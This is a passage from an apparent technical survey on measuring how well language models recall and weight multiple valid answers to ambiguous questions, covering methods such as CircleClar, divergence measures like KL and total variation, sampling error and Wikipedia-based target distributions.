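Letting a model reason before it answers can also raise complete recall. The gain was 14.0 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 12.9 for GPT-OSS-120B, but only 0.7 to 4.4 points for Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 397 billion parameters.

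Pan and colleagues also argue that reasoning can make small models drop the less familiar account. For example, when asked for the date of Marilyn Monroe's death, Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning gave 5 August 1962 and mentioned that some accounts give 4 August. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August and claimed that no reputable source gave a different date. This clearly happens sometimes, but the evidence for a general pattern is thin. Complete recall fell by 0.4 points (about four questions) for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.6 points (about seven questions) for the 2-billion-parameter model.

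To study the effect of exposure, Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a large web collection supported each account. They then estimated how recall changes when one account becomes more common and the other stays the same. The changes below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the log-transformed number of documents.

| Account that becomes more common | Complete (points) | Partial (points) | Failed (points) |
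|---|---|---|---|
| The more common one | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common one | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

More documents that give the dominant account seem to help a model answer at all, but they don't help it give both accounts. Whether it gives both depends on how often the rarer account appears. Pan and colleagues call these findings associations because they don't know what text most of the models were trained on.

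Part of the pattern may have another explanation. When both accounts are common, some pages probably discuss the disagreement itself, so a model can learn the dispute as a single fact. For instance, histories of the 1918 flu often estimate deaths at 50 million to 100 million, and 30 of the 32 models gave both figures. None of the models gave both 1974 and 1976 for the founding of Grameen Bank, although 27 gave one of them. More generally, complete recall averaged 39% when the accounts differed because of methods of measurement or estimation, but only 18% when sources reported different things.

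### Missing knowledge or poor elicitation

A model that leaves out 1974 may never have learned that date. It may also have learned the date but omitted it as too doubtful, or stopped after giving the first date. ElephantBench can't distinguish these cases because it uses only one form of each question.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tried to separate knowledge from the ability to compile a list by giving models the Wikipedia page that contained the answers. The F1 score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 84.7, and that of the small Ministral 3 3B rose from 3.3 to 37.6. The researchers conclude that missing knowledge is the main bottleneck.

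This shows that strong models can put together a good list when given a page containing the facts, but not that they lacked those facts without it. A page supplies answers a model never learned, but it also helps the model list answers it could have given if asked about them one at a time.

Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, which is how many answers exist, from model ambiguity, which is how many of those a particular model can reach. To separate the two, they ask the model about each answer individually, using a version of the question rewritten to remove the ambiguity. An answer counts as reachable if the model gives it in at least nine of ten replies.

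A listing test can measure recall against all the valid answers or only those the model can produce. Suppose a question has four valid answers, and a model can produce three but lists two. Its recall is 50% by the first measure and 67% by the second. The model doesn't know one of the missing answers, and the test failed to elicit the other.

On AmbigQA-HQ, the hand-corrected set of 100 questions, a single list from GPT-5.5 contained on average 69% of the answers that the model could reach, meaning those it gives reliably when the question is specific. Fifty separate samples contained 58%. The list's true recall may be lower, because Tang and colleagues count recall as 100% whenever a model can reach no answers.

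That convention makes recall misleading for weak models. On 1,000 questions from the original AmbigQA, the small Qwen3-4B had a recall of 85% with one list, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5. This is presumably because Qwen3-4B could often reach none of the answers, so it had none to miss. Its precision was only 16%, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5.

Formally, an answer is reachable if the model gives it with more than negligible probability when asked the original, ambiguous question, but the test uses the rewrites instead. If a model always names Scarlett Johansson when asked about the Jungle Book snake, but reliably names Sterling Holloway when asked about the 1967 film, both answers are reachable under the test, but only Johansson is under the formal definition. The test seems more useful here because it finds knowledge that the ambiguous question doesn't bring out.

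### CircleClar

The rewrites in AmbigQA-HQ come from people, and most questions have none. Tang and colleagues therefore developed CircleClar, a method that estimates which answers a model can reach without using an answer key. It relies on the rules for valid rewrites that they also used to build AmbigQA-HQ. Under those rules, every valid answer corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent rewrites (assuming that someone can write at least one for it). A model should therefore be able to go from an answer to a rewrite and back to the same answer. The method has four steps:

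1. The model lists all plausible answers to the question, six times over. A second model merges answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each candidate answer, the model writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, without giving the answer away.
3. The same model answers each new question ten times, in separate conversations.
4. CircleClar keeps a candidate if it is the most frequent reply to its own question and makes up at least six of the ten replies.

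Suppose the lists for the Jungle Book question contain Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and Phil Harris, who voiced the bear in the 1967 film. For Holloway, the model writes "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" and answers "Sterling Holloway" ten times out of ten, so CircleClar keeps him. For Harris, the model can do little better than write a similar question about the snake in the 1967 film. If it again answers "Sterling Holloway", CircleClar drops Harris.

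The table compares CircleClar with simpler methods on AmbigQA-HQ, scored against the answers each model could reach. ICE (input clarification ensembling) is an older method in which the model rewrites the question and answers the rewrites several times. Tang and colleagues adapted it to keep every answer above a certain probability.

| Method | GPT-5.4-mini, F1 | GPT-5.4-mini, exact match (%) | GPT-5.5, F1 | GPT-5.5, exact match (%) |
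|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 samples | 55.5 | 24 | 61.8 | 21 |
| One list | 59.4 | 28 | 68.5 | 35 |
| ICE | 63.9 | 31 | 77.9 | 50 |
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 54 | 68.9 | 35 |

CircleClar is much better than the alternatives for GPT-5.4-mini. For GPT-5.5, it is no better than a single list, which takes far fewer model calls. With five candidates, CircleClar needs 61 responses from the model (six lists, five rewrites and 50 answers), plus the calls to group and compare them.

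Model size probably explains the difference. The re-answering step can only remove candidates, so it mainly improves precision, and smaller models list more wrong answers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, precision was 40% with one list and 73% with CircleClar, while recall fell from 80% to 74%. GPT-5.5 already had 79% precision with one list, which left few wrong answers to remove.

CircleClar had the highest F1 in seven of the twelve combinations of four models and three datasets. ICE did best for GPT-5.5, but the comparison somewhat favours ICE. Tang and colleagues chose ICE's probability threshold separately for each model and dataset to maximise F1, whereas CircleClar used the same threshold throughout.

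The scoring may also favour methods that work through rewrites. Tang and colleagues defined the reachable answers by having each model answer rewrites ten times, and CircleClar does the same with the same prompt and judge. Sampling and listing don't use the procedure that produced the reference.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge other limits of CircleClar. It can't recover an answer that never appears in the six lists, even if the model would give that answer when asked the right question. It also keeps any mistake that the model makes consistently, such as naming Phil Harris as the voice of the snake. Finally, it produces an unranked set of answers, so it doesn't show which reading is more likely.

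### Models judge answers better than they list them

Listing every answer also seems to be difficult even when it doesn't depend on recalling facts. Chen and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by putting all the candidates in the prompt. Each task showed a model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". In one version, the model listed all the words that fit the rule. In another, it judged each word separately, answering yes or no. In a third, it wrote the rule as a short Python function, which the researchers then ran on the 15 words. A program determined the correct answers, which avoided missing entries in the answer key and errors by a judge.

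| Model | F1 when listing | F1 when judging | F1 when writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.93 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.96 | not tested |

Every model was better at judging answers than at listing them. The gap was just as clear with numbers, so language models' frequent trouble with spelling can't fully explain it. For rules such as "divisible by 3", the Qwen2.5 models scored 0.94 to 1.00 when judging but only 0.66 to 0.79 when listing.

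Copying errors are part of the problem. About 42% of the words Qwen2.5-3B listed weren't among the 15 it was given. The 14-billion-parameter model rarely made that mistake, but it still scored only 0.53 when it filled in a yes or no beside every word in a single response. It scored 0.76 when it judged the words in separate requests.

The results in the table are for models that answered without reasoning. With a small amount of reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.98 for both listing and judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 for listing and 1.00 for judging. Presumably the models used the reasoning to check the words one by one. The gap between listing and judging therefore seems to come more from answering immediately than from a fixed limit on what models can do, at least when there is a rule to apply.

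The near-perfect scores for writing the rule are less surprising than they look, because the model only had to restate in code a rule given in the prompt. Asking for a rule would still be a sensible way to get every answer to "Which numbers below 1,000 are prime?". But most questions in AmbigQA have answers that no short rule can produce, such as the actors who have voiced the snake in The Jungle Book.

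Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to AmbigQA, in which the model had to think of the candidates itself. They gave it a definition and asked for every English word with that meaning, using the dictionary database WordNet as the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B found 58% of the recorded words, but its F1 was 0.19 for listing, compared with 0.79 for judging. The gap is probably exaggerated, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms and the model lost marks for giving them.

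Even if models are better at judging, having them review their lists helps far more with wrong answers than with missing ones. Chen and colleagues gave models a list of synonyms with either two wrong words added or two correct words removed. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong words and restored 15% of the missing ones. Restoring a missing word is harder because the model has to think of it, as in the original task, rather than judge a word already in the list.

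A stronger reviewer, GPT-5.1, restored 57% of the missing synonyms. But it also proposed additions to 84% of the lists that were already complete, so it was mostly adding words whether or not any were missing.

Chen and colleagues then collected ten lists from a model and had the same model judge every candidate. This did no better overall than a single list. CircleClar uses a similar procedure but did improve on a single list for most models, possibly because it filters candidates differently. It asks the model a specific question and checks whether the model answers with the candidate, rather than asking whether the candidate is right. This makes it harder for a wrong candidate to pass just because the model tends to agree with plausible suggestions. The two studies used different tasks and models, though, so this explanation needs a direct test.

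### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

Models show a similar gap between judging whether a question is ambiguous and responding to it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. They asked each model whether each question was ambiguous. Separately, they asked the model to answer the question and checked whether it asked for clarification.

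GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked, but it requested clarification on only 0.5% of them when answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku requested clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it also did so on 5.4% of the unambiguous ones. Models generally requested clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

Su and Cardie describe this as models knowing about ambiguity but not showing it. There is good evidence that these models don't show it, but the evidence that they know about it is weaker. GPT-4o also labelled 62% of the unambiguous questions as ambiguous, so its 80% partly reflects a tendency to label questions ambiguous whether or not they are. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two types of question gives between 51% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in AmbigQA's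 labels, but the models were at best modestly good at telling the two types apart.

A model could also answer "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one", which tells the user about the ambiguity without asking anything. Su and Cardie's grading counts that as an ordinary answer, so the rate of clarifying questions is a poor measure of how often a model commits to one reading. The study appeared in May 2026 but used fairly old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

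Tang and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, on a related choice. A model should say it doesn't know if it can reach no valid answer, give the answer if it can reach exactly one, and ask the user what they meant if it can reach several. Stating this rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when necessary. Applying the rule to the number of answers that CircleClar kept led to better choices in most of the settings tested.

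## How to compare two answer distributions

Even a complete list doesn't show how often a model would give each answer if someone asked for only one. To measure that, researchers estimate the model distribution, p, and calculate how far it is from a target distribution, p\*. Tomov and colleagues do this for questions such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", with targets based on how often each answer appears in Wikipedia. In the January 2026 version of their study, the procedure has five steps:

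1. They sample 30 answers from the model and record the probability that the model gave to each.
2. They use a smaller language model to group the answers into semantic classes. They then add up the probabilities in each class and rescale the totals to sum to 1.
3. They match these classes to the target's answers in the same way, so that "It's Heat" counts as "Heat".
4. They fill in the gaps. An answer that only the model gave gets a target probability of 0, and an answer that the model never gave gets a model probability of 0.01.
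5. They compute the KL divergence between the target and the model.

Tomov and colleagues illustrate the matching with a target of 0.30 for heat, 0.34 for fuel and 0.36 for oxygen. The model in their example answers "It's Heat" with probability 0.40, carbon with 0.20 and oxygen with 0.40. It never answers fuel, so fuel gets 0.01. The divergence is then:

0.30 ln(0.30/0.40) + 0.34 ln(0.34/0.01) + 0.36 ln(0.36/0.40) = −0.09 + 1.20 − 0.04 = 1.07

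Nearly all of this score comes from the fuel term, whose size depends on the researchers' choice of 0.01. Carbon, the only wrong answer, has no term because its target probability is 0.

### What each measure penalises

The KL divergence is different in each direction. Forward KL, the version that Tomov and colleagues use, averages the logarithm of the ratio between target and model, weighted by the target:

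KL(p\*||p) = Σ p\*ᵢ ln(p\*ᵢ / pᵢ)

It is high when the model rarely gives an answer that has a substantial target probability, and infinite when the model never gives it. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

KL(p||p\*) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p\*ᵢ)

This version is infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer outside the target, but it is lenient about omissions.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p\* + p)/2:

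JS = ½ KL(p\*||m) + ½ KL(p||m)

This measure is always finite because every answer in either distribution has nonzero probability in m. With natural logarithms, it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change its value, so Tomov and colleagues use it to compare different estimates of the target.

Total variation is the simplest of the four:

TV = ½ Σ |p\*ᵢ − pᵢ|

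The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Jang and colleagues' "misplaced" probability, mentioned in the first section, is this distance.

The table compares four invented models with the target from the Frozen example, 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna.

| Model | Elsa | Anna | Wrong answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
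|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.536 | 0.264 | 0.20 | 0.22 | infinite | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

For model A, the forward KL is 0.67 ln(0.67/0.98) + 0.33 ln(0.33/0.02) = −0.255 + 0.925 = 0.67. The small negative term comes from Elsa, which the model gives as an answer too often, and the large positive term comes from Anna, which it almost never gives.

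Model B is the closest to the target on every measure, but the measures rank A and C differently. Someone who just wants the name of a princess is better off with A, which is never wrong, than with C, which is wrong a fifth of the time. Only reverse KL ranks A above C. The other three rank C higher because it names Elsa and Anna in the right proportions when it does name a princess.

Forward KL can be split exactly into a part for wrong answers and a part for imbalance among the correct ones. If w is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer (its error mass), and q is its distribution among its correct answers, then:

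KL(p\*||p) = −ln(1 − w) + KL(p\*||q)

Model C's score of 0.22 comes entirely from the first part, and A's 0.67 entirely from the second. A model that gave the valid answers in the right proportions but was wrong half the time would score 0.69, about the same as A. So you can't tell from the forward KL score alone whether a model is often wrong or always right but repetitive.

Models A and D behave almost identically, and three of the measures give them similar scores. Forward KL rises from 0.67 for A to infinity for D because it depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, and the ratio for Anna has no upper limit. Total variation depends on the difference between the probabilities. A model that answered Elsa with probability 0.36 and Anna with 0.64 would have the same total variation as A (0.31), but its forward KL would be 0.20.

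Different measures can also lead to different conclusions on real data. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared two models' answers to questions about pictures with the answers of ten people per question. For the stronger model, BEiT3, forward KL was 2.15 on the third of questions where people were most confident and 1.41 on the third where they were least confident. Total variation hardly changed, at 0.46 and 0.42. Someone who saw only the KL scores would conclude that the model matched people much better on the uncertain questions.

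### Cross-entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Forward KL is also one of the two parts of cross-entropy, the quantity that developers normally minimise when they train a language model:

CE(p\*, p) = −Σ p\*ᵢ ln pᵢ

Since ln pᵢ equals ln p\*ᵢ − ln(p\*ᵢ/pᵢ), substituting it gives:

CE(p\*, p) = −Σ p\*ᵢ ln p\*ᵢ + Σ p\*ᵢ ln(p\*ᵢ/pᵢ) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*||p)

For the Frozen question, H(p\*) is 0.63 for any model. The cross-entropy is 1.30 for model A (0.63 + 0.67) and 0.69 for model B (0.63 + 0.06). *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) has a minus sign before the entropy in its version of this derivation where there should be a plus. The error doesn't affect the paper's training method, because the entropy doesn't depend on the model.

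Minimising cross-entropy also minimises forward KL. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that training a model to predict text amounts to minimising forward KL from the training text to the model. This training strongly penalises a base model for ruling out anything that occurs in the text, but penalises it much less for giving probability to things that don't occur. Aboulalaâ connects this asymmetry with models' tendency to make things up.

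Tomov and colleagues treat the cross-entropy as the total uncertainty. They divide it into an aleatoric part, the entropy H(p\*), which would remain even for a perfect model, and an epistemic part, the KL divergence, which a better model could remove. If a question has only one correct answer, the entropy is 0 and the epistemic part is −ln p for that answer. A model that gives the correct answer with probability 0.8 scores 0.22, the same as model C.

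This interpretation depends on the target being right. Changing the target to 0.50 for each princess would raise model A's score from 0.67 to 1.27 and lower model B's from 0.06 to 0.

"Epistemic uncertainty" is best read here as the distance from the target, whatever the cause. Tomov and colleagues assume that a model could in principle represent the target, so any mismatch is reducible. But a mismatch doesn't always mean that the model lacks knowledge, despite the word "epistemic". A model that always answers Elsa gets the same score whether or not it has any information about Anna.

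### Estimating the model's probabilities

The table above uses known probabilities for the models, but researchers normally have to estimate them. If the possible answers are few and easy to list, researchers can calculate the probabilities directly. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability of that answer.

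Zhang and colleagues describe this method for requests such as rolling a twenty-sided die. They note that if one answer is the beginning of another, as "1" is of "10", the longer one can never have a higher probability, because every reply of "10" also starts with "1". They solve this problem by treating the marker that ends a reply as part of the answer.

Reading probabilities is harder for open questions, since a model can express one answer in many ways. The probability of the string "Elsa" doesn't include the probability of "Queen Elsa" or "It's Elsa". Companies that sell access to models also don't always reveal token probabilities. Most studies of open questions therefore use sampled answers.

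The question has to ask for exactly one answer, because a reply that gives several, such as all three parts of the fire triangle, doesn't belong to any single class. Tomov and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword their questions, for example from "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" to "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

The simplest estimate of a class's probability is its share of the samples. Tomov and colleagues instead add up the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled answers in each class. This can use more of the available information, but it gives wrong estimates if repeated answers are counted more than once. Suppose a model answers Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%, always with the same wording. If every repeat is counted, about 67% of the samples add 0.67 each to Elsa's total, and about 33% add 0.33 each to Anna's. The totals are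 then proportional to the squared probabilities, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.80 and 0.20.

A model that matched the target perfectly would therefore score 0.05 instead of 0, and model A would score 1.93 instead of 0.67, even with unlimited samples. Tomov and colleagues' published formula sums over all 30 samples, so it has this problem unless their code removes repeated strings first.

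*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) avoids this problem by adding up probabilities over a pool of candidate answers and using the repeated draws only to average the results. Weighting and counting may differ little for longer answers, which a model rarely repeats word for word. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the two gave nearly identical distributions on average for sentence-length answers.

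The sampling settings can matter even more. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely answers. For one-word answers, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them. A model that matches the Frozen target at temperature 1 has a forward KL of 0. At temperature 0.5, its probabilities would be 0.80 and 0.20, and its forward KL would be 0.05. At temperature 0.1, it would name Anna less than once in a thousand replies, and its forward KL would be 1.70. Raising the temperature to 2 would lower Model A's forward KL from 0.67 to 0.14.

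Researchers have no common practice for choosing sampling settings. Tomov and colleagues used each model's default settings because they wanted to test models as people actually use them. Zhang and colleagues used temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In *Every Answer Matters*, Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024) tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1 for some models and kept the one that scored best on their development questions. All three choices are defensible, but they measure different things, so scores from one study aren't comparable with scores from another.

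Some default settings also stop a model from giving unlikely answers at all. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the probability. If that share is 0.95, model A will never say Anna, because Elsa's probability alone exceeds it. Tomov and colleagues justify filling in 0.01 by saying that a model gives some probability to every possible string. That is true before top-p sampling is applied, but top-p sampling can reduce a string's probability to zero.

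### Grouping answers by meaning

The usual way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing is two-way entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" entail each other, so they count as one answer. "It is in Rome" entails "It is in Italy", but not the reverse, so they count as two answers.

Tomov and colleagues use DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to judge entailment. In the version that *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* describes, the program compares each new answer with one representative of every existing class. The answer joins a class if it and the representative entail each other, and starts a new class if it matches none of them.

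*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that grouping answers by equivalence produces well-defined classes only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if the first answer matches the second and the second matches the third, the first must match the third. An entailment model's judgements aren't always transitive. Suppose it accepts "Elsa" and "Queen Elsa" as equivalent, and "Queen Elsa" and "the Snow Queen", but not "Elsa" and "the Snow Queen". If "Queen Elsa" comes first, all three end up in one class, but if "Elsa" comes first, "the Snow Queen" gets a class of its own.

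Splitting a class by mistake makes a model look worse. A model might match the target perfectly but write "Princess Anna of Arendelle" in half of the replies that name Anna. If the program fails to recognise this as Anna, it lowers her probability from 0.33 to 0.165 and counts the rest as a wrong answer. The forward KL rises from 0 to 0.23, slightly above that of model C, which really is wrong 20% of the time.

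Merging classes by mistake has the opposite effect. If the program put Elsa and Anna in the same class, every model that named only those two would score 0, including one that always said Elsa. This mistake is more likely when answers look alike, such as the two release dates of a film.

Cheng and colleagues instead group the human answers first and then assign each model answer to a matching group. They collected the human answers by asking 100 people to supply a missing detail in an everyday situation, such as the tool someone uses to put cheese on a pizza. A group's probability is its share of the assigned answers, so a model answer that fits no group isn't counted. Model C would then have a divergence of 0, because its correct answers are in the right proportions. A model that was wrong 90% of the time would also have a divergence of 0 if its correct answers were in those proportions.

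They also scored sets of answers using human grouping and matching, then checked how closely automatic versions ranked the same sets. With human groups and automatic matching based on WordNet, the rank correlation was 0.79. Making the grouping automatic too lowered it only to 0.73. Keeping the human groups but matching answers by the similarity of their word vectors instead lowered it to 0.55, so the matching step seems to need more care than the grouping step.

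The reliability of the automatic score also depended on the kind of mistake. With human groups and WordNet matching, its correlation with the human-based score was 0.88 when the distributions lacked some answers and 0.79 when they had the answers in the wrong order of frequency. It fell to 0.25 when only the proportions were wrong. Those errors are presumably smaller, and so harder to detect through the noise. But proportions are what a divergence is supposed to add to recall, and the automatic score measured them poorly. Today's models would probably match answers better than these older tools, but even two experts who grouped the same answers independently didn't agree completely. Their agreement score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

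### Answers that never appear in the sample

A set of samples can easily miss an answer that the model sometimes gives. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of never appearing in 30 samples. The table gives this chance for other probabilities and numbers of samples.

| Probability of the answer | 10 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
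| 0.05 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 74% | 37% |

Thirty samples is more than many studies use. McCabe and colleagues describe ten as typical in research on semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's distribution over semantic classes. For five models, they compared entropy estimates from fewer samples with estimates from 100, and found that the estimates from fewer samples were too low on average.

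Missing a rare answer usually changes entropy only modestly, because an answer with a probability of 0.05 contributes only about 0.15. It can change forward KL much more. If all 30 replies are "Elsa", the score depends almost entirely on the probability that the researchers fill in for "Anna". The same replies score 0.89 with a fill-in value of 0.01 and 1.65 with 0.001, and each further division by ten adds another 0.76.

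A score estimated from sampled replies may also differ from the true score. Model A, which names Anna 2% of the time, has a true forward KL of 0.67, but researchers who estimate its probabilities by counting 30 replies will never get a score close to that. There is a 55% chance that Anna never appears, which gives a score of 0.89, and a 33% chance that she appears once, which gives 0.51. In the remaining 12% of cases, she appears at least twice and the score is 0.31 or lower.

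A fixed value can even give a model a better score for leaving out a correct answer. Suppose a model names Anna with a probability of 0.002, and the researchers use that probability as her weight. If Anna appears among the 30 replies, the forward KL is 1.42. If she doesn't, they fill in 0.01, which is five times her real probability, and the score improves to 0.89. Counting replies avoids this because an answer that appears once among 30 gets at least 0.033, which is more than the fixed 0.01.

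Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) proved in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that no estimator based on samples can guarantee a small error for every pair of distributions, however many samples it uses. This is because two models can produce practically the same samples and still have very different divergences. For example, 30 replies that all say Elsa are quite likely if Anna's probability is 0.01 (a 74% chance) and almost certain if it is 0.0001, but the forward KL is 0.89 in the first case and 2.41 in the second. Accurate estimates are possible only if the ratio between the target's probabilities and the model's has a known limit.

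The problem occurs in practice even with much larger samples. Zhang and colleagues asked three models from 2023 and 2024 for a random number from 1 to 10, 1,000 times each. One model gave only seven of the ten numbers, another gave eight and the third gave nine, so the forward KL from an equal split, computed from these counts, is infinite for all three. Reverse KL is finite. For this target it equals ln 10 minus the model's entropy, which gives 1.23 for Llama-2, 1.14 for Gemma and 0.42 for Mistral.

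### More stable scores

The most obvious remedy is to take more samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once, you need 59 samples if its probability is 0.05, and 299 if it is 0.01. The number needed to estimate forward KL reliably also depends on how far the model is from the target. For a method that adds a small constant to each count, a result from Bu and colleagues implies that the sample count should be well above the number of classes times the largest ratio of target probability to model probability. For model A, that product is 2 × 16.5, or 33. Their result concerns distributions with many classes, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 30 samples are too few.

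Cheng and colleagues used a statistical bound to choose a sample of 100 human answers per question. With up to eight groups of answers, the bound gives at least a 95% chance that the KL divergence from the sample to the true distribution is below 0.2. This justifies the size of their human sample, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the model's answers, because the final score puts the model's sample second in the KL formula, where a missing answer can make the divergence infinite. The bound puts the sample first, where a missing answer contributes nothing.

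They also collected another 30 human answers per question and scored them as if they came from a model, a check that other studies could usefully copy. These answers had a forward KL of 0.18 on the development questions and 0.06 on the test questions, even though people had produced both sets of answers being compared. A rough calculation suggests that sampling error alone would give about 0.15 for a question with eight groups, so a model that scored 0.15 on such questions could be as close to the target as people are. GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 0.66 on the test questions, far more than sampling error could explain.

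Smoothing replaces the fixed 0.01 with a value that depends on the sample size. Cheng and colleagues add one to every class's count before calculating the probabilities. If a model answers Elsa 30 times out of 30, Anna's probability becomes 1/32 and the forward KL is 0.53. The score rises to 0.90 after 100 replies of Elsa and 1.65 after 1,000. This makes more sense than a fixed value, because a longer run without Anna is stronger evidence that the model hardly ever names her. However, the same model gets a worse score when researchers sample it more, so smoothed scores are comparable only if every model has the same number of samples.

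Another approach is to estimate how much probability the sample has missed. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) discusses the Good-Turing estimate, a classic method from ecology that uses the share of observations belonging to classes seen exactly once. If two of 30 replies are answers that appear only once, the estimated unseen probability is 2/30, or 7%. This helps correct entropy estimates but is less useful for KL, because it doesn't show how much of the 7% belongs to Anna and how much to wrong answers that haven't appeared yet. And if all 30 replies are "Elsa", no answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0.

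*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that limits the influence of any one answer. Forward KL is an average of log ratios, so a single huge ratio can dominate it. The paper's coverage profile instead adds up the target probability of every answer whose target probability is at least N times the model's. "Coverage" here does not mean recall. With N set to 10, models A and D both score 0.33, because each gives Anna at most a tenth of the target probability, and models B and C score 0. D's score is the same whether the researchers fill in 0.01 or 0.001.

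The measure doesn't capture mild imbalances or show that a fifth of C's answers are wrong. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, *The Coverage Principle* found that the measure predicted success over many attempts better than KL did. It would need a separate test on short questions with several answers.

No single number measures everything of interest, so recall and error mass are worth reporting alongside a divergence that stays finite. Model D has 50% recall, no error mass and a total variation of 0.33. Model C has an error mass of 20%, will reach full recall in almost any sample of 30, and has a total variation of 0.20. These numbers show that D leaves out a correct answer and C gives wrong ones, which a forward KL score does not show.

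Estimates of total variation still contain sampling error. With 30 replies, even a model that matched the Frozen target perfectly would have an average estimated total variation of about 0.07. But this error has a known size and shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the forward KL of a model that never says Anna depends on the nonzero probability the evaluator chooses to assign to that answer.

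## Where the target distribution comes from

A divergence score depends on the target as well as the model. The table shows the forward KL (lower is better) of three models from three targets on the Frozen question. All three models only ever name Elsa or Anna. Models A and B from the previous section name Elsa 98% and 50% of the time, and a new model, E, names her 75% of the time. The first target comes from Wikipedia, the second gives both princesses equal weight, and the third comes from an invented survey in which 95% of people answered Elsa.

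| Target (Elsa, Anna) | Model A | Model B | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia counts (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Equal weights (0.50, 0.50) | 1.27 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Invented survey (0.95, 0.05) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

A different model ranks first under each target. Any of the three is defensible because they serve different purposes. Counting text shows how often writers mention an answer, and a survey shows how often people give it. A developer who wants to serve the people asking might prefer to know how often they mean each reading. Equal weights are based on a judgement that no valid answer deserves more probability than another, not on a measurement.

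### Counting mentions in Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues estimated their targets from text. They started with AmbigQA and MAQA, another set of questions with lists of valid answers, and added a probability for each answer. The results are AmbigQA\*, with 2,553 questions, and MAQA\*, with 468. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewords the question so that it asks for exactly one answer.
2. The same model picks a keyword from the question, such as "dwarf planet" for a question about the names of the recognised dwarf planets.
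3. A program finds every passage in English Wikipedia that contains both the keyword and a given answer. The index has about 65 million passages with an average length of 65 words, and it reduces words to their stems so that different forms of a word match.
4. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, reads each passage and decides whether it actually states the fact. It reads at most 1,000 passages per answer, a limit that the counts rarely reach.
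5. Dividing each answer's count by the total for all the answers gives the target probabilities.

The fourth step exists because a passage can contain the right words without stating the fact. Tomov and colleagues give the example of Steve Jobs as a founder of Apple. A passage that describes him as Apple's chief executive contains both names but doesn't say he founded the company.

For the fire-triangle question, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. Dividing by the total of 88 gives 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. The entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. The previous section used a slightly different fire-triangle target only to illustrate how to match answers. For the Frozen question, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 0.67 and 0.33.

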